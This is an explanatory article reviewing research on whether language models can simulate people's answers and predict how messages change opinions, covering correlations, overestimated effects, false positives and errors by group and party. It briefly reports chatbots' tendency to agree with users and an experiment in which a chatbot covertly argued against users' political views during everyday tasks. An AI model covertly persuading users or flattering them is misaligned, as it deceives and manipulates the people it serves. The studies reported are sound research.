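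The gain of about ten points may come from the models learning how generously a person rates messages in general, rather than which messages the person likes. Some people rate everything generously, and seven ratings are enough to reveal that. Han and colleagues' comparison with conventional programs can't rule this out, because those programs didn't have the earlier ratings as inputs. A comparison with a baseline that repeats each person's usual rating could show which explanation is right. A handful of past reactions also doesn't always help, as Hu and Collier found in a test with news posts.

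Many senders would only need to know whether a reaction will be positive, neutral or negative. When Han and colleagues merged the five options into these three, the best predictions were right 75% of the time for content, 66% for coping (whether a message would help with a craving) and 70% for quitting. Most ratings were neutral or favourable, so some of them were easy to predict.

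## Predicting how much a message changes minds

The accuracy figures for digital twins mostly measure how well a model predicts people's answers. Someone choosing between drafts of a message needs to know how much each draft would change those answers, and a model that predicts the answers poorly may still predict the changes well. If 45% of people support a policy and a leaflet would raise that to 48%, a model that predicts 60% and 63% is 15 points off both times but correctly predicts the leaflet's 3-point effect.

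### Seventy experiments

Ashwini Ashokkumar, a psychologist at Harvard, and three colleagues tested how well GPT-4 predicts such effects. Their study, published in Nature in July 2026, used an archive of 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had all filed their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that look good. This matters because a model could score well on an archive of only successes by predicting that every treatment works as intended.

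Ashokkumar and colleagues used the crowd simulation described earlier, in which GPT-4 answered as a representative range of Americans, and compared the predicted effects with the real ones. These were effects on survey answers, and effects on behaviour may be harder to predict.

The predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 draft by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 when the archive had 476 effects. A straight line through the predictions would therefore account for about 72% (0.85 squared) of the variance in the measured effects.

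### Results the model could not have read

The correlation stayed high for the many studies that came out after GPT-4's training data ended, which suggests that GPT-4 didn't score well just because that data included reports of the experiments. In the 2024 draft, the correlation for unpublished studies was 0.90.

Correlations tend to be higher when the true effects in a set vary more. The unpublished studies were a different set, so the 0.90 correlation doesn't mean that GPT-4 predicted new studies better than old ones.

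The check shows that GPT-4 wasn't just repeating the results of those studies, but its training data may still have included similar ones. For example, a new experiment on whether people like a policy more when their own party backs it resembles many older experiments. This overlap doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good forecast about a familiar kind of message, but it suggests that forecasts will be worse for a kind that nobody has studied, just as simulated polls were worse on unfamiliar questions.

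Prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, also made predictions that correlated highly with the real effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary on the study that companies can change or retire models like GPT-4 without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result. They can rerun an open-weight model unchanged years later.

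### Different topics and rival messages

The 0.85 is a pooled correlation, calculated across the effects from all 70 experiments as a single list. A pooled correlation can be high even if the model can't tell which of several messages on the same topic works best. In this invented example, three studies each test three messages, and the effects are in percentage points.

| Topic | True effects of messages A, B and C | Predicted effects |
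|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Recycling | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 6, 5 |
| An obscure local tax | 10, 11, 12 | 12, 11, 10 |

The correlation is 0.92 across all nine messages but −1, the worst possible, within each topic. The model correctly predicts that views on an obscure tax are easier to change than views on abortion. But a recycling campaign that relied on its predictions would choose message A, the weakest of the three.

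Let B be the share of the variance in effects that comes from differences between the studies' averages, and suppose this share is the same for the predictions and the true effects. Then

pooled r = B × (r between studies) + (1 − B) × (r within studies)

"Between studies" refers to the correlation of the studies' average effects, and "within studies" to the correlation that remains after subtracting each study's average. In the example, B is 0.96, and 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × (−1) = 0.92.

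The formula shows that a pooled correlation can be a poor measure of how accurately a model predicts the effects of rival messages. If the correlation between studies is 0.95 and 80% of the variance lies between studies, a pooled correlation of 0.85 implies a within-study correlation of 0.45. If only half of the variance lies between studies, the same pooled correlation implies a within-study correlation of 0.75.

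Messages can change minds more in one study than in another for reasons unrelated to their wording. One study may give people a single sentence and another a long article, and people have firmer views on some topics than on others. Predicting these differences is useful to an organisation deciding which issue to campaign on. A message writer has usually already settled the topic, the audience and the desired response, so they need predictions that correlate highly with the results within each study.

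### Fifteen megastudies

Megastudies are closer to the writer's problem because each one tests many treatments on a shared pool of participants. Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 15 of them with 606 effects, or about 40 per study, compared with about 7 in the main archive. The models' predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects than in the main archive, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

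Part of the drop may come from measurement error rather than the model. When rival messages have similar effects, more of the measured difference between them is due to chance. This limits the correlation that even a perfect forecaster can expect, as personal differences did for individual ratings. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and each measured effect is typically off by 1 point, the limit is √(1/2), or about 0.71. The same limit applies to human forecasters, so it doesn't make the comparison with experts unfair.

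Even a modest correlation can help in choosing between messages. If true effects and predictions both follow bell curves, a model whose predictions correlate with the true effects at 0.4 would pick the better of two random messages 63% of the time, compared with 82% at a correlation of 0.85. With ten drafts whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, sending the one the model ranks highest would gain about 0.6 points, on average, over picking at random, at a correlation of 0.4. Always picking the best draft would gain 1.5 points. If the drafts cost the same to send, there's little reason not to send the one the model ranks highest, provided it isn't worse in some other way.

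### How high a bar human forecasters set

In the main archive, GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which average many people's predictions. Averaging cancels out some individual mistakes, so pooled forecasts are harder to match than one typical person's guess.

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, found much the same in the study of displays of anger described earlier. GPT-4's forecasts and the experts' both correlated strongly with the real effects. In a second experiment, questioning a GPT-4 chatbot significantly improved the forecasts of participants from a university subject pool. The effects in both experiments came from one large study, so differences between unrelated studies can't explain the high correlations. But the study was about emotions, gender and how people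 perceive one another, and its effects may have been easier to tell apart than those of several similar messages.

Experts can also be a low standard for judging a model. In the booster trials, most experts picked messages that did no better than a simpler one, so a model that was only as accurate as they were would have been little help to the health system choosing a message.

Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts gave more accurate results than either alone. This happens when the two make different mistakes. If each is typically off by 2 points and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of their average is

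2 × √[(1 + ρ)/2]

If two forecasts are each typically off by 2 points, their average is typically off by 1.4 points if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the errors correlate at 0.5, and 2 if they are identical. The errors of people and GPT-4 evidently differed enough for averaging to help. By contrast, Verasight gained almost nothing when it combined GPT's and Claude's simulated poll answers. Someone who has a model's forecast would probably learn more from asking a few colleagues than from asking a second model. But if the colleagues and the model all overestimate the effect of every message, their average will also be too high.

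### Effects twice as large as the real ones

Bickley notes that GPT-4 predicted effects around twice the size of the real ones. As a result, he says, a model may correctly predict that one message will work better than another but be unreliable about how much better.

An overestimate of this size can lead researchers to test a message on too few people. Suppose GPT-4 predicts that a message will move opinion by 0.2 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large, a researcher needs about 390 people in each of two groups. If the real effect is 0.1, a test of that size has only a 29% chance of detecting it, and the researcher would most likely conclude that the message doesn't work. An 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect would require about 1,570 people per group.

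The factor of two describes the archive as a whole, so halving every prediction won't correct each one. If a message has no effect, half of a positive prediction is still too high. The factor also depends on the model, the prompt and the experiments. In the study by Park and colleagues, simulations based on demographics overestimated experimental effects about eightfold.

### Finding effects that are not there

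Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) show in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* why messages that have no effect are a particular problem. They reran 154 experiments from 50 articles in five psychology and management journals, with GPT-4 in place of the participants. All the experiments asked people to read a scenario and respond to it. The researchers left out experiments that depended on real-life memories, moods, physical measurements or group work.

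GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects that had been statistically significant in people (317 of 417), meaning that its effects were also significant and in the same direction. It reproduced only 47% of the significant interaction effects (39 of 83). In an interaction, one thing changes the effect of another, for example when an apology calms customers who have waited an hour but irritates those who have waited five minutes. A sender who wants to tailor messages to different readers needs to predict interactions.

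When the original experiment had found no significant effect, GPT-4's simulation still produced one 71.6% of the time. If 50 of 100 draft messages have an effect and 50 do not, then at these rates the simulation would show a significant effect in the right direction for 38 of the 50 that work, and a significant effect in either direction for 36 of the 50 that don't. A significant result in a simulation is therefore very weak evidence that a message works at all.

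GPT-4 may have found a few small but real effects that some of the original experiments missed, which is the optimistic reading that Cui and colleagues mention. They also simulated 1.5 times as many participants as the original studies had, which makes it easier to reach significance.

Variance compression may have contributed too. Statistical significance depends on how large a difference is relative to the spread of the answers. With n people in each of two groups, the usual test statistic is

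t = (difference between the averages / standard deviation) × √(n/2)

and a difference counts as significant when t is above about 2. Suppose a message raises ratings by 0.3 points, ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and there are 100 people per group. Then t is 1.4, which isn't significant. If simulated answers shift by the same 0.3 points but vary only half as much, t is 2.8. With 150 simulated people per group it is 3.5. The simulation has predicted the shift perfectly and still led to a different conclusion.

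Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4's effects were on average 1.43 times as large as the original effects, and only 19% of its confidence intervals (the ranges meant to contain the true value) included the original estimate. They expressed all effects as correlations, which measure a shift relative to the spread of answers, so some of the overestimate may come from GPT-4's answers varying too little rather than from its averages moving too far.

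Cui and colleagues also took their experiments from published articles, some of which may have been in GPT-4's training data. They argue against this because the journals require subscriptions and GPT-4 couldn't give details of several articles they asked about. That is weaker evidence than the publication dates Ashokkumar and colleagues used, because abstracts are free to read and other texts often describe a study's main finding.

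### Newer models

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) suggests that models differ greatly in how badly they misjudge the size of a message's effect. It used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. About half also saw an AI system's verdict next to each headline, ranging from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate". Three models then rated the same headlines, each time answering as a person with a participant's political affiliation and, where known, other characteristics.

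On average, the labels raised ratings slightly, and all three models got this direction right. Hoq and Weninger measured the size of the effect by the share of variance it explained once political affiliation was taken into account:

| | Share of variance explained by seeing labels |
|---|---|
| People | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 16.8% |

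GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model much newer than GPT-4, came close to the human figure, while the small Llama model reacted to the labels far too strongly. Hoq and Weninger set all three models to answer without randomness. This tends to reduce the spread of the answers, so the Llama figure may exaggerate how far its average rating moved.

The models also did well at predicting how much ratings would change for particular headlines, labels and political groups. Across 63 such combinations, the predicted and real changes correlated at 0.86 for GPT-5.2, 0.85 for Gemma and 0.72 for Llama. These are correlations within a single study, but much of that accuracy may be easy to achieve, because anyone would expect the label "Accurate" to raise a headline's rating more than the label "Inaccurate". Rival drafts of a message seldom contain such clear clues. One experiment also can't establish that newer models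 have stopped overestimating effects in general.

### Direction without detail

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could predict the results of three foreign-policy experiments. One described the options for responding to an epidemic in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. Another varied how many people had died in a military incident and asked participants whether the other country had acted on purpose. The third presented the same proposal as coming from different sources. Some participants answered alone, while others first discussed the question in an online chat, either as equals or as advisers to a leader who made the decision.

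For people who answered alone, GPT-4o simulations with detailed profiles led to the right conclusion in all three experiments, including that the source of the proposal had no significant effect. Without profiles, the simulations wrongly showed an effect of the source, the same kind of false positive that Cui and colleagues observed. For groups, the simulated and real effects pointed in the same direction in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would get at least five right about 11% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence. The epidemic experiment is also a version of a famous psychology experiment that GPT-4o's training data almost certainly covered.

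Zhu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could predict which kinds of people a treatment would affect more. Its results matched the human results for 91 of 108 combinations of a treatment and a personal trait, or 84%. But in all 91, neither the people nor the simulation showed a significant difference. GPT-4o missed all six significant differences that appeared in people and found eleven that didn't. Always answering "no difference" would have matched 102 of the 108, or 94%.

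The simulated answers added very little once some human data was available. With a quarter of the human answers to the individual experiments, the average error in the estimated effects was about 0.086 without the simulated answers and 0.085 with the best method of adding them. Zhu and colleagues recommend simulation for choosing which treatments to test on people. Their results support this use better than replacing the human test with simulation.

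### Arguments that changed someone's mind

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used real arguments from ChangeMyView, a forum on the website Reddit where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster marks it with the Greek letter delta. From 2,262 posts, the researchers formed 3,016 pairs of replies, each matching a reply that had earned a delta with one to the same post that hadn't. Eight models played the part of the poster, read one reply at a time and decided whether it had changed their view.

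Comparing paired replies is much closer to the problem a writer faces than comparing results across a pooled list of experiments. Both replies in a pair address the same person on the same subject, so differences in how easy posters or subjects are to argue with can't improve a model's predictions.

The models did badly. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, at 59%, and GPT-4o-mini the least, at 54%, while random guessing would get 50%. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. Someone who used GPT-5.5's verdicts to choose between the two replies, tossing a coin when both got the same verdict, would also pick the successful reply 59% of the time. Showing the model both replies and asking it to pick the better one might work better, but this study didn't test that.

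No model could have scored close to 100%, partly because the models had no information about the poster beyond the post. Some replies without a delta also did change the poster's mind, but only after further discussion. And a delta is the poster's own report of having changed their mind, which can be wrong, as Graham and Coppock showed. However, the discussions had been public for about a decade, so some of them, including their deltas, were probably in the models' training data. That could have inflated the models' scores. Chen and colleagues compared the models only with the posters' verdicts, so we can't tell from the study whether other people would have guessed better.

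Models and posters agreed on some of what makes a reply persuasive. Both favoured longer replies and replies with links. Replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility (an appeal to personal experience, expertise or an authoritative source) did best with both.

The models underestimated how often replies that relied on emotion alone changed the poster's mind. These replies succeeded 42% of the time, but the models predicted a change only 24% of the time on average. The size of this gap is uncertain because only about 60 replies, or 1% of the total, were of this kind. The models also gave too much weight to credibility. When a reply combined it with logic and emotion, they predicted a change 66% of the time, compared with the actual rate of 57%. This comparison is based on roughly 900 replies, although another model, GPT-5.1, sorted the replies into categories.

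The models also preferred replies that used much the same words as the original post, whereas posters were more often persuaded by replies that added something new. Confident wording made replies more persuasive to people but had no reliable effect on the models' preferences. A model choosing between drafts may therefore pick one that cites its sources and stays close to what the reader already said, when a new point or a personal appeal would have worked better. Asking several models wouldn't prevent this, because they agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters.

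The models' predictions also depended heavily on how the researchers put the question. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, played the poster, it accepted about 80% of the replies. As an outside observer, it predicted that only about 20% of the same replies would change the poster's mind. The true figure was 50%, because half of the replies had earned a delta. All eight models gave lower figures as observers than as the poster, and their observer figures were all too low. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to accept an argument addressed directly to it, in line with the well-known tendency of chatbots to agree with their users.

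## Why realistic answers can hide wrong effects

Researchers can't check a message's predicted effect before anyone sends it, because nobody knows the true effect yet. They can check whether simulated people answer ordinary questions much as real people do. A close match can make the predicted effect seem trustworthy too, even though it doesn't test that effect.

Suppose a charity wants to know whether a leaflet would raise support for a carbon tax, and tries two simulations. The numbers are invented.

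| | Support without the leaflet | Support with the leaflet | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50% | 53% | +3 |
| Simulation A | 52% | 51% | −1 |
| Simulation B | 62% | 65% | +3 |

Simulation A is never more than 2 points off, yet it predicts that the leaflet would backfire. Simulation B is 12 points off both times and gets the effect exactly right. The reason is that

error in the effect = (error with the message) − (error without it)

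For A this is −2 − 2 = −4, and for B it is 12 − 12 = 0. Errors that both groups share cancel out, while errors in opposite directions add up. *Wrong Together* (2026) found that part of the error canceled this way when models predicted differences between countries. But many messages change answers by only a few points, so the remaining error can easily be larger than the effect.

### Eleven climate messages in 62 countries

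Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether more realistic answers come with more accurate estimates of a message's effects. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. One message told people that 99% of climate scientists agree that the Earth is warming, mainly because of human activity. Another asked them to imagine themselves in 2030 and write a letter to their present selves.

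The experiment measured people's belief in climate change, their support for climate policies and their actions. For actions, it counted how many trees, from zero to eight, people got planted by doing an online task. Li and Ji put all three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100, so one tree is worth 12.5 points.

GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku then answered as each participant. The prompt gave the person's age, gender, country, education, possessions and politics, and their estimate of how many climate scientists agree. It also included the text of any message the person had seen. For comparison, Li and Ji predicted the same outcomes from the same kind of personal facts using linear regression, a standard statistical method.

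| Average error, in points | Regression | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers: belief | 15.3 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 18.0 |
| Individual answers: policy | 13.9 | 16.1 | 15.2 | 17.2 |
| Individual answers: trees | 39.7 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 43.2 |
| Individual answers: all three | 23.0 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 26.1 |
| Treatment effects: belief | 3.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Treatment effects: policy | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
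| Treatment effects: trees | 7.2 | 14.5 | 16.4 | 8.4 |
| Treatment effects: all three | 4.4 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.1 |

A second type of regression scored 23.7 on answers and 4.3 on effects. The language models' average error was only 7% larger than the regressions' on individual answers, but more than twice as large on effects. Claude's predictions of belief were less than 2 points worse than Gemini's, but its error in predicting effects on belief was almost double Gemini's.

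The regressions had a big advantage, though, because they were fitted to other participants' answers to the same messages. Someone sending a new message doesn't have those answers. A more useful baseline would predict that no message has any effect, but Li and Ji don't make that comparison.

The measured effects are also noisy. With 62 countries and 12 groups, each group in a country has about 80 people on average. If tree scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, chance alone will move a country's measured effect up or down by about 5 points on average. Much of the regressions' 7.2-point error on trees may therefore be noise. The language models were scored against the same noisy effects, so noise doesn't explain why they did worse.

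### Picking the prompt that looks most realistic

People setting up a simulation often try several prompts and keep the one whose answers look most like real ones. Li and Ji did the same, comparing the original prompt with five alternatives on 5,093 people who had seen no message. The best prompt also showed the model the real answers of six similar people from the same country. It cut the average error on that sample from 23.8 to 22.9 points.

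In the full experiment, this prompt gave the most realistic answers with all three models. But its predicted effects were less accurate than the original prompt's in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For trees, Gemini's average error on effects rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points and Claude's from 8.4 to 44.2. This happened even though the six examples for each participant who had seen a message came from people who had seen the same message.

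The model predicted effects much more accurately with a different prompt that asked it to infer the person's values and sense of responsibility before answering, following a psychological theory of environmental behaviour. This prompt improved the predicted effects in 8 of the 9 combinations and reduced the average error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. But in the first comparison, its answers had been no more realistic than the original prompt's, with an error of 23.8 points for both, so someone choosing a prompt by realism would have had no reason to pick it.

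Li and Ji repeated the analysis on two other climate experiments, with mixed results. In one, on resisting climate disinformation, the prompt with real examples reduced the error on answers from 28.1 to 21.1 points and the error on effects from 26.5 to 19.3. The theory-based prompt produced the least realistic answers of the three prompts, with an error of 29.7 points, but its error on effects was only 4.3. In the other experiment, on telling people about the scientific consensus, the prompts performed similarly and the models did about as well as the regressions.

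Making answers more realistic therefore doesn't always make the effects worse, but realistic answers are poor evidence that the effects are right. Across countries in the main experiment, the rank correlation between error in the answers and error in the effects was just 0.10.

### Actions that follow beliefs too closely

The models' errors were largest for the number of trees planted, and Li and Ji attribute part of the problem to how the models link beliefs to actions. Among the real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and the number of trees planted was only 0.11. In GPT's simulations, it was 0.39 with the original prompt, 0.49 with the real examples and 0.75 with the theory-based prompt. A model that links the two so strongly will tend to predict that any message that strengthens belief also gets more trees planted.

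The same tendency appears outside climate research. According to *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026), simulated people show a much stronger link between believing misinformation and sharing it than real people do. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) looked at the answers models give about themselves. In nine of eleven models, attitudes and intentions correlated more strongly than the 0.49 typical of people.

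Li and Ji edited three of the messages and ran GPT again to see what the predictions depended on. One edit only reworded the message, one took out the persuasive content, and one reversed the argument. The reversed version of the message about scientists, for instance, attributed the warming to "natural cyclical processes" instead of human activity.

Predicted attitudes generally moved in the direction the message argued for. Reversing the message about scientists reduced GPT's overestimate of the effect by 4.5 points for belief and 3.7 for policy support. Predicted actions did not follow this pattern. The error in the effect on trees changed by −0.4 points when the message was reworded, +3.5 when its persuasive content was removed and −1.3 when its argument was reversed. Nobody showed the edited messages to people, so their true effects are unknown. Still, a forecast of behaviour is of little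 use for choosing between drafts if it barely depends on which side a message argues for.

The tight link between belief and action can't fully explain the wrong effects, because the theory-based prompt had the tightest link and the most accurate effects. One possible reason for its accuracy is that the model first inferred the person's values from the profile, so the message changed its answer less. That would shrink all the predicted effects, which improves accuracy when most real effects are small.

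Telling the model to link behaviour less closely to views didn't reliably help either. When Li and Ji instructed GPT to infer views and behaviour separately, its error on trees grew by 2 to 3 points for all three messages. When they told it that behaviour usually changes less and more slowly than views, the error shrank by 2 points for one message, hardly changed for another and grew by 8 points for the third.

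Li and Ji also suggest that some messages work through experiences that aren't in the text. A participant who writes a letter from 2030 has to think about their own children, home or plans, while the model is only given the instructions for the letter.

### A message can change who the model imagines

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, describe another way in which a simulation can go wrong even if each answer is plausible. A persona prompt leaves most of a person out, and the model fills in the rest from everything else in the prompt, including the message. Suppose the prompt describes a 58-year-old woman who has received a leaflet in favour of a carbon tax. In the text a model learns from, people who receive such leaflets may often be members of environmental groups. The model may then answer as a somewhat greener woman than the one it imagines without the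 leaflet. The comparison becomes

simulated difference = effect of the message + difference between the imagined people

In a real experiment, random assignment keeps the second part close to zero. Using the same profile in both versions of a simulated experiment's prompt is a weaker safeguard, because it holds constant only the facts the profile lists.

Lin and colleagues tested for this by asking about traits that a message can't change, such as race, or might shift only slightly, such as reported ideology. They gave models the age and sex of real survey participants, followed by one of two leading statements on a political question. They then asked the simulated person about race, citizenship, party and similar traits in separate branches of the conversation. The answers differed substantially depending on which statement the person had read, though some difference would appear by chance.

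Adding more facts to the profile helped in many cases when they were relevant to the message and the question. Persona prompts often consist of facts like region, income, education and marital status, but adding these at first made the problem worse for several models. The study didn't compare the simulated effects with real ones, so it can't show how much of the error in earlier forecasts came from this problem.

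A sender can run the same check without human data. If the simulated readers of two drafts differ in race or past vote, the drafts have changed which people the model imagines as well as how they answer. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that the readers are the same, because they may differ in traits the sender didn't ask about.

### Do stronger models solve the problem?

Li and Ji used small, cheap models, two of them from 2024, and all three of their experiments were about climate change. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, tested three much stronger models, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 15 social science experiments. The models got the direction of an effect right about 80% of the time, but their predictions of its size were off by an average of 1.25 to 3.9 in Cohen's d, depending on the model.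 The smaller open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was off by 0.8. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers, and by convention a d of 0.8 is a large effect.

Much of this error probably comes from variance compression, because d becomes very large when simulated people all give nearly the same answer. In one comparison, each of the three strong models gave identical answers for everyone in a group. This part of the test has only 25 effects, so a few such cases can largely determine the average. The predicted differences in points may have been much closer to the real ones.

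In this study, the stronger models also had less realistic distributions of answers, so realism and effect accuracy rose and fell together. This doesn't contradict Li and Ji, who measured realism by the average error on individual answers and measured effects in points. A realistic spread of answers matters directly for d, but not for an effect in points.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, found the opposite error with Claude Sonnet 5.5. They simulated two experiments in which researchers told people how many others support action on climate change. One had 4,003 American participants, and its message said that 79% of Americans think people in the United States should try to fight global warming. Sonnet's predictions matched the human results on three of four tests of what people intended to do. But a forecast of no effect would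 have matched all four, because the real effects on intentions were so small.

The message changed what people believed about others' views by 0.351 standard deviations, but Sonnet predicted a change of 0.065, less than a fifth of that. The profiles contained people's answers from before the message, and Sonnet's predictions may have stayed too close to those answers. Shao and colleagues decided to highlight this result only after seeing the data, so other experiments need to confirm it.

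They also applied the no-effect baseline to GPT-4's predictions for the archive of 70 American survey experiments. For the 156 comparisons that the original researchers had made hypotheses about, they counted a prediction as a match if it was reliably within 0.2 standard deviations of the real effect. GPT-4 matched 58, and always predicting zero matched 72. GPT-4's predictions still contained information, since they matched 16 effects that the zero forecast missed, when chance would have produced fewer than two. Their average squared error was also 10% smaller than the zero forecast's, a modest gain given that they correlated with the real effects at 0.81.

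Stronger models have not removed the problem. The effects they predict are sometimes too large and sometimes too small, so knowing only that a simulation used a recent model isn't enough to predict the direction of its error.

### Weeks of exposure

All these simulations put the message in the prompt, so the simulated person always reads it once, right before answering. Real messages often compete for attention over weeks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much this matters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters from three American states use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began arguing against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used the ordinary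 chatbot for all eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in the share of people who would vote for a payment of $1,500 a month. The 1-point change is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

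One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot seldom had an opening. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject at all. Someone forecasting such a campaign could try to allow for this:

effect of the campaign = share of people reached × effect on those reached

The experiment raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Multiplying 0.51 by the 0.36 from the open conversation predicts an effect of 0.18, still five times the actual effect. Among those reached, the effect was about 0.07, probably because a brief aside persuades less than a whole conversation about the subject. Timing may also have contributed, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey.

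Repetition didn't make up for this. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but the effect on them was no larger. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect over time.

No published study appears to have compared a language model's predictions with what people thought or did after weeks of repeated messages. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) calls predicting the results of long-running studies an unsolved task, and its test uses a survey that follows people's lives, not their exposure to messages. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compares models with people who gave their opinions before and after reading Reddit comments, but it tests one set of comments per topic.

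The closest test of repetition is *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026), which has no new human data. People tend to rate a claim as truer if they have seen it before. In the study, four small models scrolled through five simulated social media feeds, with one claim appearing in all five, and then rated that claim and some new ones. Gemma 3 rated the repeated claim as truer, much as people do. Qwen2.5 rated it as truer, but also as more important and more interesting. Llama 3.1 rated it as slightly truer but lower on other qualities, and GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change. A forecast of what a fifth reminder would add could therefore depend on which model is used.

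## Which groups and countries are predicted worst

Accuracy depends on the audience as well as the model. Shor and colleagues compared about 30 models' answers to 30 policy questions with those of Americans in a large 2021 survey. The typical error of Google's Gemini 3 Flash was 6.7 percentage points for the population as a whole, but 20.0 points for Democrats and 33.3 for Republicans. The errors for the two parties mostly went in opposite directions and cancelled out in the total, so checking only the total would not have revealed them.

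### Too far apart or too much alike

A simulation can exaggerate the differences between groups and erase those within them. In this invented example, five younger and five older patients rate from 0 to 10 how upsetting they would find a letter.

| | Younger patients | Older patients | Gap between averages | Patients at 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 3 |
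| Groups too far apart | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3 | 3 |
| People too much alike | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Both errors | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 3 | 5 |

The overall average is 5.5 in every row. When the simulation exaggerates the difference between the groups, it predicts the right number of very upset patients but places them all in the older group. When it makes people within each group too similar, it predicts both groups' averages correctly but no very upset patients.

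The two errors are easy to confuse if a study measures gaps in standard deviations, because a gap in these units grows when answers vary too little. If a model predicted both groups' averages correctly but halved the spread within each group, the real gap of about 0.7 standard deviations would appear as about 1.4.

In Pew's test of digital twins, the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, according to Smith and colleagues. The best-known evidence that models also understate variation within groups comes from Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. They had four models from 2023 answer open questions as members of 16 groups, such as Black women or people with impaired vision, and collected 100 answers per group and question. The models' answers were less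 varied than those of 3,200 human participants for nearly every group and on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to fall into only three.

When asked what it is like to be a non-binary person in America, the models often wrote about the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, as if this were the same for everyone. Human participants gave more complicated accounts, and one used both "he" and "they". A sender who asked such a model how non-binary readers would react to a form letter would probably get an answer almost entirely about pronouns.

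### Which party comes out worst

Three research groups have broken down errors by American political party, with conflicting results. In Pew Research Center's test, the twins were especially error-prone for Republicans. Pew also reports that in the wider research, AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate how much people disagree. Shor and colleagues found the largest errors among Republicans for every model but one. But in Verasight's strongest simulated poll, the largest errors were among Democrats.

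| Error in percentage points | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shor and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.4 | 11.2 | 29.2 | 8.9 |
| Shor and colleagues, GPT-5 mini | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 | 9.7 |
| Shor and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| Morris and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 13.8 | 10.4 | 11.7 | 6.6 |

The first three rows give the median error across questions and the last row gives the average, so the errors are only roughly comparable across rows. In every row, though, the error for everyone combined is smaller than the error for any party.

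The studies also disagree about the direction of the errors. Shor and colleagues placed people and their simulated counterparts on a single left-right scale, based on all their answers. Of the 27 models, 26 put the parties too far apart, usually at more than twice the real distance. Morris and colleagues found that simulated Republicans and Democrats both leaned too weakly toward their own party's side, so each group came out too close to an even split.

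Some of this conflict probably comes from how the two teams collected answers. If each simulated person gives the most likely answer for their profile, a group can look unanimous, as in the flu-shot example. Morris and colleagues avoided this by averaging probabilities, but averaging doesn't explain why the parties ended up too close together.

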